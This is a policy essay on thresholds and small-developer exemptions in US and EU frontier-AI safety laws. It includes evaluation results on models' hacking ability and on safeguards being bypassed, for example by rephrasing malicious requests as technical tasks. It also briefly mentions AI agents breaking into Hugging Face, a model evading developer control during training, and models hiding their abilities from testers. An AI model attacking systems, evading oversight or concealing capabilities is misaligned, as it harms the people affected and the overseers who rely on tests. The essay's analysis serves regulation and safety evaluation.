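A laboratory whose revenue doubles every year might go from $300 million to $600 million without landing in the range. Its value also depends on investors expecting further growth, so stopping at $500 million could cost it far more than $5 million. A French family business, by contrast, could stay at 49 employees for decades without disappointing investors. At most, a growing laboratory is likely to move a contract from December to January, which would keep it in the lower tier for one more year at best.

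Bunching seems more plausible at a compute threshold. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^25 operations could cut it by 5% and avoid the EU's systemic-risk duties, probably with little effect on the model, but one planning 5 × 10^25 would have to give up 80% of its compute, which would defeat the purpose of the run. Developers have less to gain from staying below the American threshold of 10^26, because the duties that begin there are light for a company with low revenue.

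It would be hard to tell whether developers already do this. The European think tank interface put the number of models above the EU's threshold at about 33 in 2025, and many developers don't publish their compute. For example, the estimate for Mistral's Large 3 is too rough to show whether the model is above or below the threshold.

### Chips, staff and data

Compliance is a small item next to the other costs of competing at the frontier. The Future Society broke down the investment in a 10^26 model as follows:

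| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and other hardware | €1.94 billion |
| Staff for one year | €41 million |
| Energy | €9 million |
| Compliance | €1.4 million |

Renting the chips makes the difference much smaller, but at Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million, renting would still cost around 50 times as much as compliance.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects the largest training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars and argues that no startup will be able to raise the money. On this view, compute thresholds affect only the very largest companies and their partners, and compliance is a small fraction of their costs. He gives no calculation for the compliance claim, though The Future Society's figures support it for the largest models.

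Belfield's argument depends on developers continuing to improve models mainly by adding compute. He accepts that better algorithms, or ways to spread training across many sites, would weaken it. If capable models became much cheaper to train, a fixed compliance cost would take up a larger share of each model's budget. That would strengthen the worry about entrenchment, provided that the law's thresholds also fell far enough to cover the cheaper models.

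Safety rules could make it even harder for small developers to hire specialist staff. The highest salary The Future Society used, about €425,000 a year, came from an Anthropic advertisement for a researcher to test models for dangerous cyber capabilities. Few people can do this work, and a law that makes every developer hire them will tend to raise their pay. A small developer has to compete with Anthropic and Google for these researchers. Public testing tools or free evaluations by a government institute would help it more than shorter forms to fill in.

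Established developers also have data that a newcomer can't easily buy, such as records of how millions of people use their products. Frontier safety laws do little to increase or reduce this advantage.

### How rules can help a newcomer

California's law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, so a new laboratory can read several of them before writing its own policy. It still has to run the tests, but it doesn't have to work out from scratch which ones matter. Without the law, companies could keep more of this information private.

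Outside reviews could help a new developer win customers, because banks and hospitals already know Microsoft but have little reason to trust a company that is a year old. Homewood and colleagues argue that a review can reassure customers who can't inspect a model themselves, and that a developer that seeks one early may build a better reputation. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments ask for audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence.

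That last proposal could also undo the law's relief for small developers. If large customers won't buy from a company without an audit, a startup that wants to sell to them would have to pay for one even if it is exempt from the Illinois duty. Audits with several levels, such as those Brundage and colleagues describe, would help only if buyers accepted a cheaper level for less sensitive uses.

A new rule can also create new businesses. After the GDPR took effect, websites' use of privacy-compliance vendors more than doubled, even as they dropped other vendors. Illinois's audit duty will probably increase demand for AI auditors too, some of which will be startups. This benefits those companies but not startups that train models.

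Similar state laws also save developers work. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three frontier laws as sharing one core template, so a startup can write one transparency report and use it in all three states. If each state had chosen its own threshold and definition of an incident, Google could have assigned a lawyer to each state's law, but a fifty-person laboratory probably couldn't have.

### Capture is a motive, entrenchment is an effect

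David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which concerns a company's motives in pushing for a rule. Entrenchment is the rule's effect on competition once it applies, and either can happen without the other.

The GDPR is a good example of entrenchment without capture, at least in the short term. It was meant to limit what companies do with personal data, and French regulators later fined Google and Facebook over their use of cookies, the small files that track visitors. Yet those two companies gained the most market share among web vendors when enforcement began.

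OpenAI's proposal for a federal law could end up favoring smaller developers. On 2 June 2026, the company published a blueprint that would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Suspicion about OpenAI's motives is reasonable, since one of the largest developers was offering Congress a full set of rules for its own industry. But if Congress copied the state laws with their size tiers, OpenAI would have heavier duties than its smaller rivals.

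The same applies to opponents' predictions. The AI Alliance predicted that the RAISE Act would narrow the New York market to a few proprietary models. This could be checked by counting how many developers offer models in the state before and after January 2027, and by seeing whether customers move to the largest ones. But the results would provide little evidence about the bill the group criticized, because New York has since replaced it with a lighter law.

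Large companies may have more influence over how a statute is applied than over the statute itself. An agency has to decide what a good audit looks like and which tests are adequate, and companies with full-time policy staff can answer every consultation. If the resulting standard describes what OpenAI and Google already do, complying will cost them little and a newcomer a lot, even if nobody intended that. California's criteria for designating independent verification organizations will be an early example of how such details are decided.

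## How dangerous can a model from an exempt developer be?

The state frontier laws leave two gaps. A developer that trains a capable model with no more than 10^26 operations has no duties under them, and one that trains a larger model but earns $500 million a year or less has only light duties. The first gap almost certainly includes a model that has completed a simulated attack on a company's network. The second is mostly a future risk, because no developer is publicly known to be in it.

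### Capable models below the thresholds

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. V3 is now well behind the best models, but newer open-weight models are also below 10^26. The table applies the same formula to figures from two developers' technical reports, *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and covers only pre-training.

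| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

V4-Pro is only 3% below the EU's compute threshold, so later training could easily have pushed it over the limit. DeepSeek trained specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one. It isn't clear whether the EU's exclusion for a parent model's compute covers specialists that the same company built for distillation.

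Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is much larger. It uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article. At that size, training would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot used about that many for K2, so K3 is probably above the threshold. Reaching 10^26 operations would take 160 trillion tokens, almost five times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

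GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June 2026, almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train too. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares its model with several open models that use between 40 and 55 billion parameters per token, apparently including GLM-5.2. Even at 55 billion, Z.ai would have had to train on about 300 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

Large companies also benefit from this gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10^24 operations to train. That is too few for the state laws to count it as a frontier model, so the safety framework OpenAI has to follow for its frontier models doesn't have to cover it.

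### How far behind the frontier they are

Open-weight models are the best available evidence on this gap because outsiders can test them freely and their developers often publish enough to estimate compute. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap in their scores was about as large as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

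Government testers found similar delays. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 had roughly the general ability of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page has a later comparison that covers GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

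| Tester | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures may understate the lag on unfamiliar work. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and GPT-5.5 at 81%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 42% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to a public test but not to a private one, though the two tests also measure different skills.

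Developers' own results need similar caution. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's broader measure still put GLM-5.3 half a year behind.

The lag also doesn't show whether followers will keep up. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

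### What the models can do in an attack

AISI tests models' hacking ability partly on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports these results, along with a test of how well models turn a flaw in Chrome's software into a working attack:

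| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Chrome flaws that gave the attacker full control, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 0 |
| Leading US models | 28.5 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

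Even one success in ten matters, because an attacker can try again. If the true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since a failed attack may alert the victim. The simulation also had no active defenders and was designed with a route to the end, so it doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

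A result from October comes closer to real attacks. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working one-click attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. This weakens one of the main reassurances about the lag, that defenders can use the best closed models to repair flaws before open models catch up, because a published repair can itself show an attacker where the flaw is.

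There is much less evidence on biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures how readily the model answers such questions but not how useful its answers are.

These tests show that a model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations can be useful to a criminal, but none of them shows that an exempt model could cause harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic.

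### Why a fixed threshold ages

Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute a developer needs for a given capability. If the amount needed falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in January 2026 would take 10^25 about 2.1 years later, in early 2028, or about ten months later, in November 2026, if the amount falls sixteenfold a year.

Developers' own claims support rates close to both of these rates. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a roughly 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency over K2, released a year earlier. At that rate, the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls tenfold in two and a half years.

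DeepSeek's claims suggest a faster rate. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's September model has at most 16 billion active parameters but, before post-training, performs about as well as V4-Pro, which has 49 billion. If DeepSeek trained both on the same number of tokens, the compute needed for this performance fell threefold in about five months, or around fifteenfold a year. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, because training the newer model on more tokens would cancel part of the reduction.

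Comparisons between different companies' models give implausibly high rates of decline in the compute needed to reach a given score. In Epoch AI's index, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scores almost the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, with an eighth of the estimated compute. Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4 with about 1/86 of the estimated compute, although Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative.

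 Such gaps reflect more than better algorithms. A follower can copy published methods, skip the leader's failed experiments or train on the leader's outputs.

A fixed compute threshold is least suited to biological risks. A dangerous hacking capability may become less dangerous within a year if defenders use the time to fix their software. People's vulnerability to pathogens can't be fixed in the same way, so help with a biological weapon could stay just as dangerous while the compute required keeps falling.

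### Distillation and computing power at run time

Training thresholds largely miss capability that a model gains through distillation, or training on another model's outputs, and New York removed the one clause that addressed this. It is hard to tell how much distillation contributes. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

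American startups also use other companies' models to train their own. Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026).

Distillation may pass on some abilities better than others. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) ranks Kimi K3 second to Fable 5 on a test of office work, but K3 was far behind the leading US models in the government hacking tests. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If that is right, a distilled model could be less dangerous than its scores on popular benchmarks imply.

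Thresholds also don't count the computing power a model uses while it works. A developer can improve a model's results by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Ansari argues that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in one design might need only 10^24 in another that uses more computing power at run time. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but DeepSeek's results are consistent with the argument. V4-Flash took about a quarter of V4-Pro's pre-training compute and reached comparable results on reasoning tasks when DeepSeek let it reason for longer. It remained weaker on factual knowledge and the hardest multi-step tasks.

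The compute for a single attack is tiny next to the compute for training. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so for V4-Pro a 100-million-token attempt on AISI's network takes roughly:

2 × (4.9 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 9.8 × 10^18 FLOP

An attack run uses about a millionth of the model's pre-training compute. According to AISI, such a run costs $1.19 for V4-Pro, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for Opus 4.6. Counting one attack's run-time compute toward a training threshold would therefore barely change the total, and regulators would need to assess what the model can do when someone lets it run for a long time.

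### How many models are above 10^26?

Nobody outside the companies can reliably count the models that exceed the compute thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used five times the American threshold, and that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, fell below it at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Both estimates are speculative, and Epoch AI gives no compute figure for most models released in 2026. Any forecast for 2027 or 2030 therefore starts from a very uncertain count.

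If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every 2.1 years, a training run of 10^26 operations, which Heim and Koessler priced at about $70 million in 2024, would cost about $26 million in 2027 and $10 million in 2030. A shortage of chips could keep prices higher. But at $10 million, even a low-budget developer could cross the threshold, and most of the companies that cross it might be in the lower revenue tier.

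### Laboratories with money and few sales

Z.ai is the clearest example of a company that could enter the second gap. CAISI reports that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of about $65 billion in July 2026. It raised about $4 billion that month, enough to pay for more than 50 training runs of 10^26 operations at Heim and Koessler's price.

Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continues, it will reach $210 million in 2026, $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028. At that rate, the state laws would let Z.ai release a model trained with 10^26 operations before 1 January 2029 without publishing a safety framework. It published none for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

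xAI was only about two years old when it released Grok 4, but it probably wouldn't have been a smaller developer under these laws. They add the revenue of companies under common control, and Elon Musk controls other companies with large sales.

Whether a laboratory such as Thinking Machines is in the second gap depends on its training compute and its revenue. The state laws don't require a smaller developer to publish either figure, so a company could be in it without the public knowing.

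### Are smaller developers less careful?

Independent tests found weaker safeguards in models from smaller developers, though the results depend on how testers phrase the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop attacks as part of a longer technical task. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in tests by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

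Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused, but complied when AISI asked again.

GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to get the model to follow them. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked. GLM-5.2 also resisted CAISI's own tailored attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the US models.

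These differences may also reflect where the developers are based and how they release their models. The smaller developers in the tests are Chinese and publish their weights, while the larger ones are American and mostly don't. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor users, block dangerous requests and ban accounts. Once a company publishes them, anyone can remove the model's tendency to refuse, however much the company spent on instilling it. None of these assessments isolates the effect of size by comparing large and small developers that release their models in the same way.

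Large companies' safeguards also fail. The UK government reported in December 2025 that AISI had found ways around the protections of every system it tested, and that some companies' systems were better protected than others. The Next Web reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of methods that reliably defeated the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Z.ai took more care with its next model, GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. No American frontier law required this of a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But two weeks is short, and the released model could still carry out the Firefox attacks.

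### Where the most capable models come from

Large companies still build the most capable models, which is the strongest argument for focusing on them. In the independent tests above, the leading models come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A new danger is therefore likely to appear first in a model from a developer that has the full set of duties, which would give officials a few months' warning before an exempt developer's model poses the same danger.

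The best-known AI incident of 2026 also involved a large company. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI had far more money and safety staff than any exempt developer, but these did not prevent the incident.

This record probably undercounts harm from smaller developers' models. OpenAI can monitor its own agents, but Z.ai can't see what people do with downloaded copies of GLM-5.2. If criminals used one of these copies in an attack, the victim might never learn which model was involved.

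The Hugging Face incident also showed a benefit of open weights, because the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware group, which can change its tactics in a week.

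## Should catastrophic-risk rules exempt developers by size?

Regulators can fairly excuse small developers from paperwork, but size is a poor reason to excuse a developer from finding out whether its model is dangerous. Much of the disagreement about exemptions comes from a wider one about what should trigger a developer's duties: the company's spending, the model's training compute, the model's measured abilities, or how people use it.

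The table shows how one version of each rule applies to the four developers from the comparison of federal bills. A, B and C have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and they spend $3 billion, $1.2 billion and $0.8 billion a year on AI, respectively. D has little money but has a capable model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations.

| What triggers the duties | Developers covered |
|---|---|
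| The company spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | A and B |
| Training the model took over 10^26 operations | A, B and C |
| Tests show that the model has a dangerous ability | Any of the four, including D |
| Someone uses the model in a regulated way | None of the four merely for training a model |

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that duties should begin when a company has spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an example. Their argument has four steps:

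1. Much of the danger comes from how a company works, not from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable algorithm, an employee might sabotage safety systems, or the company might run dozens of small models together.
2. Training compute is hard to define and a poor guide to ability. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover.
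3. The leading companies change more slowly than their models, so legislators without technical training can keep a spending threshold up to date.
4. A high threshold spares startups and lets regulators concentrate on the companies where the most serious risks will arise.

Critics mainly dispute the claim that serious risks will stay limited to the developers that spend the most. DeepSeek is the usual counterexample, and government tests of hacking ability in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 provide newer ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if highly dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer for those models.

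Their trigger covers well-funded laboratories that have no sales. It applies to A, which California treats as a smaller developer, and the words "plans to spend" would bring in a new laboratory before it has produced its first accounts. A company might try to avoid the trigger by dividing its research among several subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one.

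### Regulating by training compute

Heim and Koessler favor compute thresholds because training compute is linked to a model's abilities. They would use the thresholds only to select models for testing. They expect most small developers to be exempt without any rule about company size, because large training runs are expensive. The Institute for Law and AI also prefers compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer.

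Critics argue that compute no longer tracks ability closely enough, even for a first selection. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model pre-trained with 10^25 operations would perform like one pre-trained with 2 × 10^26, but Heim and Koessler would count only the 10^25. They also recommend the counting method of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that this method leaves a "distillation loophole", because it ignores the compute used to train the parent model from which another model is distilled.

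These objections show that a compute threshold misses some dangerous models, but they don't provide another measure of ability that is available before training. Heim and Koessler also offer a useful rule that cruder measures should trigger cheaper and less final duties. Compute can justify requiring a notification and a round of tests, but requiring expensive safeguards takes better evidence of danger. By this standard the state laws are badly designed, because they decide who needs a safety framework based on revenue, which is an even weaker indicator of danger than compute.

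### Regulating by what the model can do

The frontier laws are meant to prevent mass deaths and billion-dollar damage, so they could cover any model with abilities that might cause such harm. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, argues that compute thresholds put models with identical abilities under different rules, because a developer can distil or compress a large model into one that needs much less compute. The thresholds may also cover too many models. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. He wants the US testing centre CAISI to write a definition based on ability and keep it current.

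The dispute is over whether anyone can measure dangerous abilities reliably and early enough. Belfield points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training or release, and by then someone may have stolen the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a danger triggers new duties, a company has a reason not to look. Outside testers would reduce that incentive.

The definition also needs either a moving standard or a fixed one. Maldonado wants to cover the relatively small number of models at the current frontier. Under this moving standard, a model could drop out of the rules because its rivals had improved, even though it would be just as helpful to someone making a biological weapon. A fixed standard, such as a certain level of help to an untrained person in making such a weapon, would keep that model covered. It would also cover D if D's model reached that level,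 however far D was behind the leaders.

### Regulating use

In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) set out a16z's case for regulating the use of AI instead of its development. They argue that thresholds on compute or cost treat inputs as if they were harms. Costs are also hard to assign, because developers build on each other's models. They estimate that the final training run for a DeepSeek model based on Meta's Llama probably cost under $1,000, but that all the related research at the two companies cost closer to $1 billion.

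They recommend that lawmakers who still want a threshold base it on revenue, because revenue shows that a product has reached the market and that its developer can pay for lawyers. They would set the threshold very high. One of their examples is a Texas proposal that sets it at $100 billion, 200 times the figure in SB 53.

Critics reject the assumption that the law can wait until someone uses the model. A thief can steal the weights of a lab that has no customers, and a model could evade its developer's control during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that users usually can't detect a dangerous tendency that arose in training, and may be harmed by it. They also dispute that rules on use are less burdensome. They think HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, might have required an employer to complete an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media.

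### The victim's loss and the developer's revenue

An engineered disease kills people just as surely if the model that helped design it came from a fifty-person laboratory. That is the basic objection to exemptions by size. It can be written as a test for whether a duty is worth its cost:

yearly chance of disaster × loss × share of the risk the duty removes > yearly cost of the duty

Suppose the loss is $1 billion, the duty removes a fifth of the risk, and it costs $2 million a year. The duty is worthwhile if the yearly chance of disaster is above 1%:

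$2 million ÷ ($1 billion × 0.2) = 0.01

The developer's revenue doesn't appear in the calculation, but its size can affect the other figures. A small developer may have fewer users and therefore fewer who would misuse the model. But it may also have weaker safeguards, or publish its weights and so be unable to monitor users.

A duty can also harm the public if it drives out a useful newcomer. Suppose the duty has a 1% chance each year of closing a laboratory worth $500 million to the public. That adds $5 million to the yearly cost, so the duty is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster exceeds 3.5%. For a disaster that costs $100 billion, that figure falls to 0.035%. The value of newcomers is therefore a good reason to exempt them from rules against moderate harms, but a much weaker reason to exempt them from rules against the worst harms. Nobody has reliable figures for the chance of such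 disasters, so the calculation can't determine where to set a threshold.

Another argument for exemptions is that regulators have limited time, and each additional company they oversee takes experts away from the largest ones. This justifies inspecting small developers less often, but not exempting them from the rules. Tax authorities, for example, audit few small businesses, though all of them owe tax.

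Small developers are also less able to pay for harm they cause. A laboratory with $50 million in assets could pay only 5% of a $1 billion loss, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to be careful than it gives a company that could pay in full. This weakens the case for relying on courts after harm occurs and supports more checks on small developers beforehand.

### How other industries treat small companies

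*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses American rules for aviation, medicines and nuclear power as models for approving AI systems before release. Banking is the main example of regulation by company size.

| Industry | Rule | What changes for a small company |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The regulator certifies an aircraft's design, and separately the manufacture of copies | It still needs both certificates |
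| Nuclear power | A company needs a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it | It still needs both |
| Medicines | A new drug goes through laboratory research, clinical trials and official review | The trials remain, but the regulator can waive the application fee for a first drug if the company has under 500 staff |
| Banking | Banks with $250 billion or more in assets get extra scrutiny | It avoids the extra scrutiny but is still a regulated bank |

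In the first three industries, a small manufacturer has to show that its product is safe, because the product can do as much harm as a large company's. The fee waiver for medicines is a helpful precedent for AI because it lowers the cost of approval without lowering the standard.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than pharmaceuticals. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, they argue, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A chatbot can become risky in the same way, because the company updates and monitors it every day. But the comparison is weaker on size, because a laboratory's revenue is a poor guide to the damage its model could do, while a bank's assets are a rough measure of the damage its failure would do.

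Requiring full approval before release would be a heavy burden on a startup, which must pay for staff and chips while it waits. Mark and Scher consider approval legally sound but warn that official procedures may be too slow for AI.

### Designs between exemption and full duty

| Design | Cost to a startup | What it catches | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few duties for everyone | Low until something goes wrong | Incidents that developers know about | Not looking, or not reporting |
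| Tiers | Low at first, then a large step up | Mainly the largest developers | Staying just below a threshold |
| Grace period after crossing a threshold | The same as full duty, but later | Every developer, after a delay | Releasing a risky model before the period ends |
| Capability test that triggers duties | One round of tests, and more if the model fails | Dangerous models from developers of any size | Making the model hide its abilities |
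| Shared or subsidised evaluation | Mostly staff time | Whatever the tests cover | Giving testers a safer version |
| Compulsory liability insurance | A yearly premium | Risks that insurers can price | Buying a policy with wide exclusions |

A few duties could apply to every developer, and incident reporting is the obvious candidate. But Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that people often fail to report bad reactions to vaccines even when the law requires it. In aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports on the regulator's behalf. A similar channel for AI could make a small developer less afraid to report a near miss.

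The choice of measure matters more than the number of tiers. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Brad Carson's group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover companies that have begun a training run of at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. This would cover A, B and C, whose runs would each cost about $140 million at Heim and Koessler's price. A would be covered despite having no sales, because the blueprint has no revenue condition. D would have no duties, although ARI wants the regulator to eventually adopt a definition based on capability.

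Grace periods suit duties such as writing a framework or hiring an auditor. The FRONTIER Act and Illinois's audit rule both allow 90 days. A grace period makes little sense for testing a model before release, since the model could cause harm during those 90 days. For an open-weight model, even a short grace period could amount to a permanent exemption.

**Capability tests.** To decide which of the many small models to test, a regulator could set a low compute threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, above which officials could order a short test but nothing more. This would follow Heim and Koessler's rule of attaching light duties to crude measures. If the model passed, the developer would have no further duties until it made a major change to the model. Someone other than the developer should run the test, since a company can tune its model to hide its capabilities.

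Brundage and colleagues discuss paying auditors through an industry levy, a fund run by the regulator, or insurers. They don't yet recommend one because there is little evidence on how well each works. If ten large developers each spent $5 billion a year, a 0.1% levy on that spending would raise $50 million, enough for 50 evaluations at $1 million each. The levy would also stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors, an arrangement that can encourage lenient reports.

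The shortage of testers may be a bigger problem than the money. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on independent safety assessment of frontier AI. ARI would have government examiners do all the work at first and add private examiners only as a market for them develops.

Another way to share the work is a self-regulatory organisation like those in finance. An article in Lawfare describes one whose rules would bind all frontier developers, and reports that the executive branch is considering the idea. Small developers would need a real say in the rules, or the largest members could write them to suit themselves.

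Insurance would help when a developer is too poor to pay for the harm it causes. If an insurer put the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss at 0.1%, the expected loss would be $1 million a year, and the premium would be somewhat higher. The premium would depend on the model and its safeguards, so a careful startup could pay less than a large developer that took fewer precautions. However, insurers have almost no record of AI disasters on which to base their estimates, and they may exclude the worst disasters from coverage. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly which exclusions they will allow.

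Combining designs would probably work better than using any single one. Incident reporting and a subsidised test could apply to small developers with capable models, while audits and detailed frameworks could wait until a company had the money for them. Money raised or spent would be a better guide than revenue to whether a company could afford them.

### A small developer that publishes its weights

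Suppose D plans to publish its model's weights, and nobody knows whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Most of the designs above assume that the developer can still control its model after release, but D can't once people have copies.

Emergency powers have the same weakness. ARI would let senior officials order a recall, which would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. A recall could work against A if A kept its model on its own servers, but an order to D would only stop further downloads from D's website.

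Any useful check on D must therefore come before release. OpenAI's preparation for its open-weight model gpt-oss is a possible template. According to Brundage and colleagues, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to increase certain dangerous abilities as part of its risk assessment, and asked outsiders to criticise that assessment. Fine-tuning is a better test than prompting the released version for help, because an attacker can fine-tune the model too.

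The computing for such a test needn't be expensive. At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, D's original training run would cost about $2.1 million, so fine-tuning with 1% as much compute would cost about $21,000. Biology and security experts would cost far more, so D is a good candidate for a subsidised evaluation. By contrast, The Future Society estimates that full compliance would cost about €0.8 million for an even smaller model, which is more than a third of the cost of D's training run.

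One reason not to demand too much is that startups and researchers depend on open models, and defenders use them too. Another is that D's release adds little danger if equally capable weights are already available to download. The test should therefore be how much more harm someone could do with D's model than with models anyone can already get. Many releases would probably pass.

If the model failed the test, D could try to remove the dangerous knowledge and test it again, or offer the model only through its own servers. Having to run its own servers could ruin a startup whose whole plan was to give its model away, because it would need to pay for chips and monitor its users. That burden is serious, but it would fall only on developers whose models had failed.

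In the United States, a rule that blocked publication would also face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They expect courts to allow an approval system with proper procedural safeguards if Congress first gives an agency the power to run it. But the law on software as speech is unsettled. In the 1990s, a federal court held that an academic's encryption code was protected speech, and the Supreme Court never ruled on the dispute.

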